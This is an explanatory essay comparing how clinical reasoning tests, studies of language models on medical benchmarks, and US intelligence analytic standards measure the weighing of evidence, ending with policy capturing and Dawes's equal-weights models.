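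A second objection is that cautious candidates may gain an unfair advantage. An answer of +1 sits between 0 and +2, so it often earns partial credit whether the panel favors 0 or +2. A candidate who knows this can avoid the ends of the scale without knowing any more medicine. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, checked an extreme version of this strategy on three existing tests. Guessing at random produced scores at least two standard deviations below the average of real candidates. Answering 0 every time did better than guessing, but still scored about 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations below that average. Examiners can weaken the strategy further by including fewer items whose most popular answer is 0.

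These results rule out the crudest trick, but they don't settle whether a knowledgeable candidate would gain by changing every +2 to +1. Lineberry and colleagues recommended replacing the five answers with three, so that candidates say only whether a fact supports the hypothesis, counts against it or does neither. Candidates could then no longer gain marks by avoiding extremes, but the test would no longer measure how much a fact counts, which was its main attraction.

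### Language models take the test

Liam McCoy and colleagues gave language models script concordance questions in a 2025 *NEJM AI* study. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarizes the final version. The benchmark contained 750 questions from ten datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. The researchers compared ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents.

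OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o (63.9%) and o1-preview (58.2%), DeepSeek R1 (55.5%) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (52.1%). The better models matched or beat students on several of the examinations, but none reached the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

All of these except GPT-4o are *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They usually beat other models on medical multiple-choice questions, but three of them lost to GPT-4o here. PcMED Project suggests that training a model to explain its thinking step by step might make it less flexible under uncertainty. But o3, also a reasoning model, came first. The models also come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of what reasoning training does.

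The pattern of answers is more informative. The models, especially the reasoning models, chose −2 and +2 too often, and they often did not answer 0 when a new fact should have changed nothing. The first fault may partly reflect how they used the scale. On the item about arm pain, a model that answered +2 would get the direction right but lose half a mark. If +2 meant "clearly more likely" to the model and "almost certain" to the panel, they might have agreed about the patient. The second fault is harder to excuse, because 0 should mean the same thing to every reader of the scale.

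A tester could separate these faults by reporting two numbers, one for how often a model gets the direction right and another for how far its answers lie from 0 compared with the panel's. Readers can't tell from the combined score whether a model with 58% got the direction of the evidence wrong or only exaggerated its strength.

These results come from models of 2024 and early 2025. The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, covered only four models, all from 2024, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. Much stronger models have since replaced those tested in both versions. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (2026) suggests that a gap between knowledge and judgment persisted in later models. On its prenatal diagnosis examination, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% on questions that asked them to match related items, but on questions about individual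 cases, even the best model fell as much as 25 percentage points behind a chief physician. However, that examination did not use script concordance scoring, and one chief physician is a weak basis for comparison.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

In April 2026, two large studies of medical AI came out within three weeks of each other. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley et al., 2026, *Science*) reported that o1-preview and its successor o1 outperformed physicians across six experiments. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail et al., 2026, *JAMA Network Open*) tested 21 models, including the much newer GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, and concluded that none was ready for unsupervised use with patients. These models often failed more than 80% of the questions about differential diagnosis.

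Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two doctors scored its list of possible diagnoses from 0 to 5, with full marks if the exact diagnosis appeared anywhere on the list. Rao and colleagues used 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, with questions that require selecting every correct option. A model passed a question only if it selected all the correct options and no wrong ones. A model that names the right disease along with nine doubtful ones can therefore get full marks in the first study and fail in the second.

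The first method rewards coverage. In the *Science* study, o1-preview's list included the right diagnosis in 78.3% of cases but ranked it first in only 52%. In about a third of the cases where the model listed the right diagnosis, it ranked another one first. The lower figure is more useful to a doctor who can order only one test.

The second method fails an answer for any mistake, which makes competent answers look worse than they are. This could explain how Rao and colleagues report overall accuracy between 81% and 90% but failure rates above 80% on one type of question. Suppose a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly with an independent probability of 82%. It would get all eight right only 0.82⁸, or about 20%, of the time, so its failure rate would be about 80%.

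Rao and colleagues interpret the failures as a tendency to settle on a single answer too early. That may be so, but a failed question doesn't show whether the model left out a disease that belonged on the list or added one that didn't, and these are opposite faults in an advisor.

Their summary score also needs care. They plot a model's accuracy in five domains, from differential diagnosis to treatment, as distances along five spokes, then join the points and measure the area inside. They argue that this reveals differences that ordinary accuracy hides. If the five accuracies are *a*₁ to *a*₅, the area as a share of the maximum is (*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁)/5. When a model is equally accurate in all five domains, this is its accuracy squared, so accuracies of 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.64 and 0.81. Squaring widens the gap without adding any information, and the two measures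 ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. The score also depends on the order of the spokes, because each accuracy is multiplied only by its neighbors.

The studies also ran the models differently. Rao and colleagues left the optional reasoning settings off, so they measured GPT-5 and the other models below full strength. They tested no doctors and say their study wasn't designed to compare models with clinicians, so doctors might have failed just as many questions.

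### Points for listing things

The *Science* study included five cases about managing patients. The median score was 89% for o1-preview and 34% for physicians using conventional resources, such as reference works and internet searches. Two doctors scored the model's answers with a rubric that an earlier study had developed with 25 experts.

The blogger allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, argues that this rubric mostly rewards listing things. One question, about a patient losing weight involuntarily, offers 19 points across 22 items and takes none away for unnecessary tests. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient can afford enough food. This is the patient management problem again, with a candidate that never gets tired of choosing. (Rubrics don't have to work this way, and OpenAI's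 medical benchmark HealthBench includes criteria that subtract points.)

The study's scoring of test plans had a similar weakness. The preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) reproduces o1-preview's plan for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The patient's doctors had started with a single scan, while the plan listed more than 30 tests and consultations, including a bone marrow biopsy "if indicated". The plan scored 1 out of 2, for "helpful".

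Still, the criticism explains only part of the result. GPT-4 can also write long lists, yet its median on the same five cases was 42%, less than half of o1-preview's. The *Science* study also included real emergency patients, for whom the model and two attending physicians could each give at most five diagnoses. o1 did better than both physicians when the least information was available, so some of its advantage remains when answers are limited in length. A tester could measure how much of the 55-point gap remains by rerunning the five management cases and limiting physicians and models to three actions per question. The physicians would need to be retested because their scores came from an earlier study.

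Another experiment measured presentation and priorities separately. Doctors rated how well answers to 20 teaching cases documented their reasoning, on a scale up to 10. The model got a perfect score on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. The researchers also measured the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those dangerous to overlook, that each answer included. The model's median of 92% was not significantly higher than the physicians'. With only 18 answers from each, a real difference could have gone unnoticed, but it was clearly much smaller than the difference in presentation.

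### Weighing a test result

The experiment that comes closest to measuring how a model weighs evidence has attracted much less attention. Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview to estimate the probability of a disease before a test and again after a positive or negative result. They compared its estimates with those of 553 clinicians and with reference ranges that experts had taken from the medical literature. The task resembles a script concordance item, but its answer key comes from research on patients instead of a panel's opinions.

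The *odds* of a disease are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that the patient does not, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. We can calculate how much weight each group gave to a positive result by dividing its estimated odds after the test by its estimated odds before it. The table shows this calculation for figures from the preprint, using the midpoint of each reference range and the median estimate of each group.

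| Suspected condition | Reference | o1-preview | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 33.5% → 55.5% (×2.5) | 70% → 94.9% (×8) | 80% → 95% (×4.8) |
| Breast cancer | 0.25% → 6% (×25) | 0.3% → 2.8% (×9.6) | 5% → 50% (×19) |
| Cardiac ischemia | 2.7% → 6.5% (×2.5) | 5% → 10.9% (×2.3) | 10% → 70% (×21) |
| Urinary tract infection | 0.5% → 4.2% (×8.6) | 15% → 90% (×51) | 20% → 80% (×16) |

The factors are rough, particularly for urinary infections, where the reference ranges start at zero, but they show that a good final estimate doesn't require good weighing. For breast cancer, o1-preview started with the right estimate, gave the test result too little weight, and still ended up close to the reference range of 3% to 9%. The clinicians gave the result about the right weight but ended up far above the range because they started at 5%, some 20 times too high.

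By this measure, the clinicians weighed the positive result better than o1-preview in three of the four cases, although the model's overall estimates were often closer to the reference. The model gave far too much weight to the tests for pneumonia and urinary infection, which fits McCoy's finding that models overused extreme answers. Four cases are too few to establish a general pattern, and a current model might do much better.

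The cardiac case shows how an expert panel could penalize a better-informed answer. The clinicians treated a positive stress test as about eight times stronger evidence than the literature supports. If ten of them had set the key for a script concordance test, they would probably have agreed on +2, and a candidate who knew the research and answered +1 would have lost marks.

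## The US intelligence community's standards for judging analysis

Intelligence agencies have fewer right answers to check their work against than medical examiners do. An analyst who warns of an attack that never comes may not learn whether the enemy called it off or never planned it. US agencies therefore grade the reasoning in their reports and also track what happens. Since 2007 their main guide has been Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), a set of standards for writing and evaluating analysis.

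Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 followed two failures. The agencies did not foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in October 2002 they wrongly reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 Congress passed a law that created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee the agencies and required regular reviews of their reports. *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop, 2024) traces four standards to that law and says ICD 203 later raised the number to eight and then nine.

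Part of the Iraq failure concerned the weight given to a single source, an informant code-named Curve Ball. He was arguably the most important source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, recount that the only US intelligence official to have met him warned the CIA that he might not be credible. A CIA official replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". If the claim depended on Curve Ball, doubts about him should have weakened it greatly. But the reply suggests that the failure was partly political, as several critics of the reforms argue, and better standards for analysts would not have fixed that.

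### What the nine standards ask for

The directive's current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets out nine "tradecraft" standards, which analysts know by one-word names.

| Standard | What a report should do |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods |
| Uncertainty | Express and explain the uncertainty of its major judgments |
| Distinguishing | Separate information from assumptions and judgments |
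| Alternatives | Analyze alternatives |
| Relevance | Be relevant to its readers and address implications |
| Logic | Argue clearly and logically |
| Consistency | Explain whether its judgments have changed, and why |
| Accuracy | Make accurate judgments |
| Visual | Use visual information where appropriate |

ODNI's evaluators apply these standards with a 26-page Rating Scale that does not appear to be public. Tim van Gelder, who worked on a University of Melbourne project that tested the scale, describes it in a blog post. For most standards, evaluators choose among poor (0), fair (1), good (2) and excellent (3). Two evaluators agree on the grades and a third checks them. For Accuracy, the options are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", so a report apparently gets the top grade for stating its judgments clearly and without conditions. This makes some sense, because evaluators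 often can't know yet whether a forecast is right, but a clear, confident report could do well on Accuracy even if it is completely wrong.

Several standards come close to requiring analysts to say how much each consideration matters. Under Sourcing, ODNI encourages analysts to explain which sources are "most important to key analytic judgments". Under Distinguishing, they should state any assumption that is the "linchpin" of an argument and explain what follows if it is wrong. Checking what follows if something is wrong is the test for a pivotal consideration, although ODNI applies it to assumptions and not to evidence. The Alternatives standard requires analysts to assess plausible rival hypotheses, and the Logic standard requires them to acknowledge significant information on both sides.

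None of the nine standards directly covers whether the analyst gave the most important consideration the most weight. An analyst could name Curve Ball as the main source, describe the doubts about him, acknowledge the contrary evidence, discuss another explanation, and still rely on him far too heavily. A careful evaluator might lower the report's grade for Logic, because ODNI also wants evidence to support judgments "effectively", but another might give it top marks for containing everything on the list.

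The standards also cover only part of an advisor's job. US intelligence agencies do not recommend policies, so their analysts weigh evidence about what is true or likely to happen. In the free-bus example, they could estimate how many people would ride, but they would leave the council to decide whether the extra riders are worth the lost fares. Even the Relevance standard is about telling readers what they need to know, not choosing between the things they value. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, criticizes the list for putting Relevance only fifth. It also calls for analysts to prioritize the key reports and filter out unnecessary details, which is closer to weighing considerations than most of the directive's wording.

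The nine standards have stayed the same since 2015. Later amendments covered matters such as annual training and the official who handles analysts' complaints. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still dated ICD 203 to January 2015 in a copy from July 2026. Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* recommended in 2024 that ODNI amend the standards to cover AI tools. ODNI instead issued a separate directive on AI in January 2025. ODNI was also working on a policy framework and standards to speed up the agencies' use of AI, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

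### Fifteen raters and 64 reports

Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the first version of ICD 203, said in 2008 that data on thousands of reports showed analysis was getting better. That conclusion depends on evaluators applying the standards consistently, and researchers outside government published nothing about their consistency until about ten years later.

Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, recruited 15 people who had graduate training and had marked essays but had never used the Rating Scale. They practiced on sample reports for two hours, discussing their disagreements, and then each graded the same 64 reports over four days. The reports addressed four invented intelligence problems that contained all the information needed to solve them. The researchers left out Consistency, because there were no previous reports to compare the new ones with, and added up the grades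 on the other eight standards.

The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.37, so noise contributed more to one rater's scores than real differences between reports did. Averaging scores across raters raised the coefficient to 0.50 for two raters, 0.61 for three and 0.90 for fifteen. The formula given earlier for combining exam cases also works for raters and predicts almost the same figures, 0.63 for three and 0.90 for fifteen.

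Averaging ratings cancels out individual quirks, but not preferences all the raters share, such as a liking for tidy headings. The 0.90 figure is therefore evidence that the ratings are reliable, but it doesn't show that they are valid.

Dropping the Visual standard improved reliability almost as much as doubling the number of raters. Reliability was 0.76 for three raters without the standard and 0.77 for six raters with it. The raters didn't consider visual information critical to good reasoning on these problems, and they found the standard hard to apply, so counting it equally with the others may have mostly added noise.

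A similar statistical argument for dropping Accuracy is less convincing. The researchers calculated *Cronbach's alpha*, a measure of how closely the grades on different standards rise and fall together. It averaged 0.61, and removing both Visual and Accuracy raised it to 0.71. But they calculated it separately for each report, so it mainly measures whether raters who were generous on one standard were also generous on the others, which isn't obviously a good thing. A grading system for intelligence reports also shouldn't leave out accuracy just to look more consistent.

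After they finished, the raters described their frustrations in a survey and a group discussion. One complaint was "box-ticking", or giving marks for including something regardless of how well the writer did it. A rater said the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another recalled a report that scored highly without answering the question. Raters also disliked having to grade a report "fair" if it stated a probability without explaining it, but lower if it tried to explain the probability and made a mistake.

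Some of the complaints were about weights. The scale has no instructions for combining grades into a total, and one rater objected that some criteria were "literally more important than others". Marcoci and colleagues suspect that raters applied their own weights, which could have influenced their grades. For example, a rater who thinks sourcing matters less may be tempted to raise a well-argued report's other grades to make up for its poor sourcing, while a rater who thinks it matters more may not.

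Professional evaluators might grade more reliably because they know the subject, have more practice and discuss their grades, while the researchers averaged independent scores. But real intelligence reports are harder to judge than answers to self-contained problems, so the reliability of ODNI's own grades could be higher or lower than these figures.

### What training adds

The 2018 article by Marcoci and colleagues describes two smaller experiments on training. In the first, 41 postgraduates had half an hour to read the scale and then graded 27 reports, with three raters for each. The reliability of the three raters' combined scores was only 0.29, as was their correlation with expert judges' scores. In the second, 36 other postgraduates first spent 45 minutes in small groups agreeing on grades for a practice report. Reliability and correlation with the experts' scores were both higher,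 at 0.61.

Those results probably exaggerate the effect of the 45-minute training. The second experiment used only 13 of the original reports, which the researchers picked because the first raters had disagreed most about them. Some of that disagreement was presumably due to chance and would have shrunk with any new raters, trained or not.

The way the researchers formed the groups may also have raised the figure. Each group trained together and then graded a report that no other group graded. If one group had settled on a lenient reading of the scale, all three members would have given the report high scores, and their shared leniency would have raised the coefficient as if it were a real difference in quality. A simpler measure, the average gap between two people grading the same report, changed less. For the reports used in both experiments, it fell from 5.6 points to 4.1 on a 24-point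 scale.

The closer match with the experts is better evidence for training, because shared leniency wouldn't produce it. But with only 13 reports, the match could be due to chance. The experts were also members of the research team who had been testing the website where the reports were written. They had discussed the problems at length, so they knew them well but may also have preferred the same kinds of answers.

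After training, raters agreed more about Uncertainty, Alternatives, Relevance and Visual, but still disagreed substantially about Sourcing, Accuracy and Logic. It may be easier to agree that a report discusses another hypothesis than to agree on whether its argument works, which is the judgment that matters most for weighing considerations.

### How to combine the grades

Evaluators who agree on every grade still need a way to decide how good the report is overall. ODNI's scale has no rule for this, and the evaluators may not calculate a total. But managers like single numbers, and van Gelder considers four ways to produce one.

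The simplest way to combine the grades is to add them up, which makes a chart worth as much as a valid argument. A weighted sum can make Logic count for more, but somebody has to choose the weights, and the right ones may vary with the kind of report. A minimum rule, such as requiring excellent reasoning for an excellent overall grade, can prevent strengths elsewhere from making up for a serious fault. Multiplying the grades is harsher, since a single zero makes the product zero.

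Three invented reports are graded on the eight standards that use the 0–3 scale. The first is excellent on everything except Logic, where it is poor. The second is good on everything. The third contains no charts, so it is excellent on everything except Visual. Under the minimum rule in the table, a report's overall grade is its average grade, rounded to the nearest level, or its Logic grade, whichever is lower.

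| Method | Poor logic, otherwise excellent | Good throughout | No charts, otherwise excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 21/24 = 88% | 16/24 = 67% | 21/24 = 88% |
| Weighted sum, Logic × 4 | 21/33 = 64% | 22/33 = 67% | 30/33 = 91% |
| Minimum rule | Poor | Good | Excellent |
| Product | 0 | 256/6,561 = 4% | 0 |

If the scores are simply added, the report whose argument doesn't work easily beats the one that is good throughout, and it ties with the report whose only fault is that it has no charts. A modest change in the weights doesn't fix this, because logic has to count more than 3.5 times as much as each of the other standards before the report that is good throughout overtakes the badly argued one. Multiplying the scores eliminates the badly argued report, but it also eliminates the one without charts and gives the report that is good throughout only 4% of the maximum.

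The minimum rule looks best here, though it can be unreliable in practice. Marcoci and colleagues tested a set of such rules in 2018. To reach the highest of five levels, a report had to be excellent on five standards and at least good on the other three. Among untrained raters, reliability was about zero under these rules, compared with 0.29 for the sum of the grades. If a rater lowers one grade from excellent to good, the report may drop a whole level under the rules, but it loses only one point out of 24 under the sum. After training, three-rater reliability was 0.49 for the rules and 0.61 for the sum, and the sum also matched the experts slightly better. The samples were too small to show that adding is better, but strict rules clearly depend on raters who agree about the grades.

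Van Gelder also suggests starting with full marks and subtracting points for specific faults. An experienced evaluator who notices in the first minute that the whole report depends on one dubious informant could then mark it down without checking all nine standards. A novice using this method might miss the problem and give the report full marks. Evaluators could instead compare reports in pairs and say which is better, without choosing any weights for the standards.

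These methods set the relative weights of standards such as Logic and Visual. The analyst has to weigh evidence, for example by deciding how much an informant's story should count compared with a satellite photograph. An evaluator with perfect weights for the nine standards could still be unable to tell whether the analyst had ranked the evidence correctly by importance.

### Which evidence separates the explanations

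Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, told analysts to judge evidence by its diagnosticity, or how well it helps them distinguish between possible explanations. His example in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which also contains the chapter on horse handicappers described earlier, was a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to show which illness the patient has.

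Suppose an analyst initially thinks an army near a border is equally likely to be preparing an invasion or only an exercise. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose the analyst starts with a 50% probability of an invasion, then sees hundreds of alarming tanks. If the chance of seeing them is 90% both before an invasion and in an exercise, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the probability stays at 50%. The analyst then learns that field hospitals are stocking blood. If this has a 60% chance of happening before an invasion and a 10% chance in an exercise, the ratio is 0.6/0.1 = 6. The odds of an invasion rise from 1:1 to 6:1, which raises the probability to about 86%.

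A report that spent three pages on the tanks and one line on the blood would therefore have its emphasis backwards. Likelihood ratios measure weight here much as the change in odds after a medical test did, but analysts rarely have anything like patient records from which to calculate the probabilities. They usually have to estimate them, and two analysts could reasonably give very different figures for the blood.

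If a second informant reports that the hospitals are stocking blood, the analyst can't simply multiply by 6 again, because the second informant may have heard it from the first. Doing so could count the same evidence twice, like counting "less exhaust" separately from "cleaner air" in the bus example.

Heuer built diagnosticity into a technique called *analysis of competing hypotheses*. The analyst lists the plausible hypotheses along the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then works across each row, marking whether the evidence is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. The analyst can drop evidence that gets the same mark in every column. The analyst then tries to disprove hypotheses instead of collecting support for a favorite, and usually ends up preferring the one with the least evidence against it.

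Heuer's example was whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein had said publicly that he would not. Heuer marked this statement as consistent with every hypothesis, because Saddam might have said the same thing while planning a major attack. In a later step, the analyst identifies the few items the conclusion depends on and considers what would happen if they were wrong or misleading. This step tests for pivotal evidence more directly than anything in ICD 203.

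But counting the marks can obscure how much weight each fact deserves. Suppose the analyst of the border crisis also has three minor facts, such as a general going on leave, each with a 40% chance of happening before an invasion and a 50% chance in an exercise. Each has a likelihood ratio of 0.8. If they are independent, all the evidence together has a ratio of 6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 3.1, and the probability of an invasion is about 75%. However, if the analyst marks each fact against the hypothesis it fits less well, the table will have three marks against an invasion and only one against an exercise, and anyone who simply counts them will expect an exercise. Heuer warned analysts not to let the table dictate the conclusion, but that warning may not help someone who needs the table because weighing evidence is hard.

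### Does the technique improve judgment?

Agencies taught analysis of competing hypotheses for years with little evidence that it worked. Marcoci and colleagues cite a review of 12 structured techniques for analysts that found credible research on only three and consistently good experimental results for only one. They also cite Welton Chang and colleagues, who argue that splitting a hard judgment into many smaller ones can create more chances to make mistakes.

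Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested Heuer's technique in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019). They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without it on a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated. The analysts who had learned the technique did not follow all its steps. There was mixed evidence that it reduced *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. The technique may even have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

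*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), a related article by Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami, reports that analysts who used the technique were better than the others at judging how useful each piece of information was, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. The training had apparently helped them recognize diagnostic evidence but not draw a conclusion from it. If they had been tested only on recognizing such evidence, the training would have looked successful.

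The researchers got a much larger improvement by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. As with the graders in Melbourne, combining several people's judgments worked better than giving one person a more elaborate procedure.

In an experiment published in 2019, Martha Whitesmith tested whether the technique protected people from confirmation bias and from giving information too much weight because of where it came in a sequence. She found no significant benefit for either. An earlier experiment by Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that the technique reduced confirmation bias, but only among people with no professional experience in analysis.

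These experiments used short, artificial problems, and a technique might be more useful on a case with hundreds of documents, where an analyst can easily forget a hypothesis. A written table also lets a colleague see why the analyst rejected an explanation. But neither benefit would justify scoring a report higher on weighing because it contains a table of hypotheses. According to the Cipher Brief piece, AI tools can now test alternative hypotheses at scale, which removes much of the labor. In these experiments, however, people had difficulty using the evidence after they had sorted it.

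### Gemini and Copilot on the rating scale

In an article for the *International Journal of Intelligence and CounterIntelligence*, John Borek and Seth Marcotte used ODNI's Rating Scale to evaluate writing by Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, and compared the results with those of human analysts. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models did best on Alternatives, Relevance and Logic, but struggled to describe the quality and credibility of sources, to express uncertainty, and to distinguish facts from assumptions and judgments.

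The standards on which the models did best include Alternatives and Logic, the two closest to weighing, but this may not show that the models weigh considerations well. The university's summary calls these strengths "communication-related", which is plausible because language models can imitate the form of expert argument, as described earlier. If evaluators give marks for form, as the Melbourne raters complained, a model could do well without having judged which explanation the evidence favored.

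The weak marks make the box-ticking explanation a little less likely. If the evaluators had been rewarding headings, the models should have done well on Distinguishing too, the standard on which the Melbourne raters thought headings earned too much credit. The low grade suggests that Borek and Marcotte looked beyond headings, at least on that standard. This may have been easier there because a reader can point to an assumption that a report presents as fact, while a discussion of alternatives can give the wrong one too much weight without any sentence being obviously false.

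Strong Logic combined with weak Sourcing is also a concern, because how much weight an informant's story deserves depends largely on how credible the informant is. A model that can't tell a good source from a bad one may build an orderly argument on the bad one, and readers will probably find it more persuasive because it is orderly. The task may partly explain the weak Sourcing, though. A human analyst may know how a source obtained the information and whether the source has been reliable before. A chatbot has only what it receives or can find, so it may have had no record of a source's reliability to describe.

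The results also predate February 2026, and both companies have since released newer models. It would be more useful to change the test than to repeat it on those models. A tester could write two versions of the same file on Iraq's weapons plants, identical except that the official who met Curve Ball finds him credible in the first and unreliable in the second. The model's estimate that the plants exist should be considerably lower for the second version. But a model that writes an excellent paragraph about the doubts could earn top marks for Sourcing on both versions, even if the doubts lower its estimate only from 80% to 78%.

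The file would also need a third version, with a similar warning about an informant whose story has no bearing on the plants. As in the earlier test with irrelevant details, this warning should not change the model's estimate.

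## Inferring an advisor's weights from its choices

Changing one fact in a file, such as an informant's credibility, shows whether that fact affects an advisor's answer. By changing several facts across many files, a tester can estimate how much each one affects the answer. Psychologists call this method *policy capturing* and call the facts that vary *cues*. The "policy" is the advisor's usual way of weighing things. The method doesn't require known right answers or the advisor's explanations, but it requires many decisions.

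*Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes a typical example, in which Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton studied how 81 British judges decided on bail. The researchers chose nine cues, such as the seriousness of the offense and the defendant's community ties, after reading legal guidelines, interviewing judges and watching hearings. They wrote 41 imaginary cases in which the cues varied. Each judge decided every case, then ranked the cues by importance. Seven cases were repeats, included to test whether judges would decide the same way twice. The researchers left another seven out of the statistical analysis to check whether its results predicted new decisions.

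The method also works on a small scale. Suppose an advisor rates, from 0 to 100, how strongly it would recommend free buses to each of eight invented cities. The cities differ on three cues, and every combination appears once.

| Residents without cars | Peak-hour crowding | Reliance on fares | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Light | Low | 80 |
| Many | Light | High | 56 |
| Many | Heavy | Low | 70 |
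| Many | Heavy | High | 54 |
| Few | Light | Low | 46 |
| Few | Light | High | 30 |
| Few | Heavy | Low | 44 |
| Few | Heavy | High | 20 |

The average rating is 65 for cities where many residents lack cars and 35 for the others, so this cue has a weight of +30. The same subtraction gives −6 for heavy crowding and −20 for high reliance on fares. A *regression*, the standard procedure for finding the weights that best predict a set of numbers, gives the same weights here. Its formula starts at 48 for a city where few residents lack cars, crowding is light and reliance on fares is low, then adds the weight of each cue that applies. The result is within two points of every rating.

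The tester then asks the advisor to divide 100 points among the cues by importance. The advisor gives 40 to crowding and 30 to each of the others. But its ratings imply about 54 for residents without cars, 36 for fares and 11 for crowding, so crowding evidently affects its ratings much less than the advisor reported.

That conclusion depends on the cases. If "high" and "low" reliance on fares meant 11% and 10% of the transport budget, the cue would barely change the ratings even if the advisor treated revenue as very important. The tester has to tell the advisor how much each cue varies before asking for its weights. The cues also have to vary independently. If every crowded city relied heavily on fares, the tester couldn't tell whether crowding or reliance on fares had lowered the ratings. But real cities might well combine cues in this way, so cases with independent cues may be unrealistic.

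A single weight per cue can also be too simple. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had two stockbrokers rate stocks on 11 factors and found that how they used one factor often depended on others. An advisor might likewise ignore crowding in a city with spare buses and treat it as decisive in a city without them, in which case the regression would estimate a moderate weight that the advisor never used.

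### Separating knowledge from consistency

Captured weights show how an advisor decides, but not whether it decides well. When the tester knows what happened in each case, a second regression can show how well the same cues predict the outcomes. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond developed this comparison from the *lens model* of his teacher Egon Brunswik, in which a person perceives a hidden fact only through several imperfect cues. In 1964 Hammond and his colleagues put the comparison into an equation, usually written in a simplified form:

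*r*ₐ = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *r*ₐ | Accuracy: the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes |
| *G* | Knowledge: the correlation between the predictions of the judge's formula and those of the outcome formula |
| *R*ₑ | Predictability of the world: how closely the outcome formula fits the outcomes |
| *R*ₛ | Consistency: how closely the judge's formula fits the judgments |
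| *C* | The correlation between what the two formulas fail to explain |

*C* is above zero if, for example, the advisor correctly uses a fact that the tester left out. It is usually small, so accuracy is roughly *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ. Suppose predictability (*R*ₑ) is 0.8. An advisor with perfect weights (*G* = 1) who applies them erratically (*R*ₛ = 0.6) has an accuracy of 0.48. So does an advisor who applies poor weights (*G* = 0.6) with perfect consistency (*R*ₛ = 1). A tester who measured only accuracy couldn't tell them apart, although averaging several answers would help only the first.

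Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected results from 259 tasks, covering almost 320,000 judgments. On average, knowledge was 0.81, consistency 0.80, predictability 0.79 and accuracy 0.55. Replacing each judge with their own formula would have raised average accuracy to about 0.64, because a formula always treats identical cases alike. Knowledge was lower with more than three cues (0.71 compared with 0.88), which is discouraging for policy questions with dozens of considerations.

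*G* can be high even if the judge's weights are wrong. When two cues nearly always rise and fall together, a judge who relies entirely on one will make almost the same predictions as a judge who uses both. Without data on outcomes, as in the bail study, the tester can estimate a judge's weights and consistency but not *G*.

### Dawes's case for equal weights

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes argued that the exact weights often hardly matter. One of his examples was admission to graduate school in psychology at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at only 0.19 with the ratings that professors later gave the students. Dawes took three cues (test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college), put them on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The total correlated with the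 professors' ratings at 0.48.

He and Bernard Corrigan had also tried random weights. They drew 10,000 sets of weights for each problem, fixing only the direction of each cue so that, for example, better grades always counted in a student's favor. The table gives the average correlation with the truth for four of their problems. The last column is for weights fitted to some of the real outcomes and tested on the rest.

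| Prediction | Judges | Judges' own formulas | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
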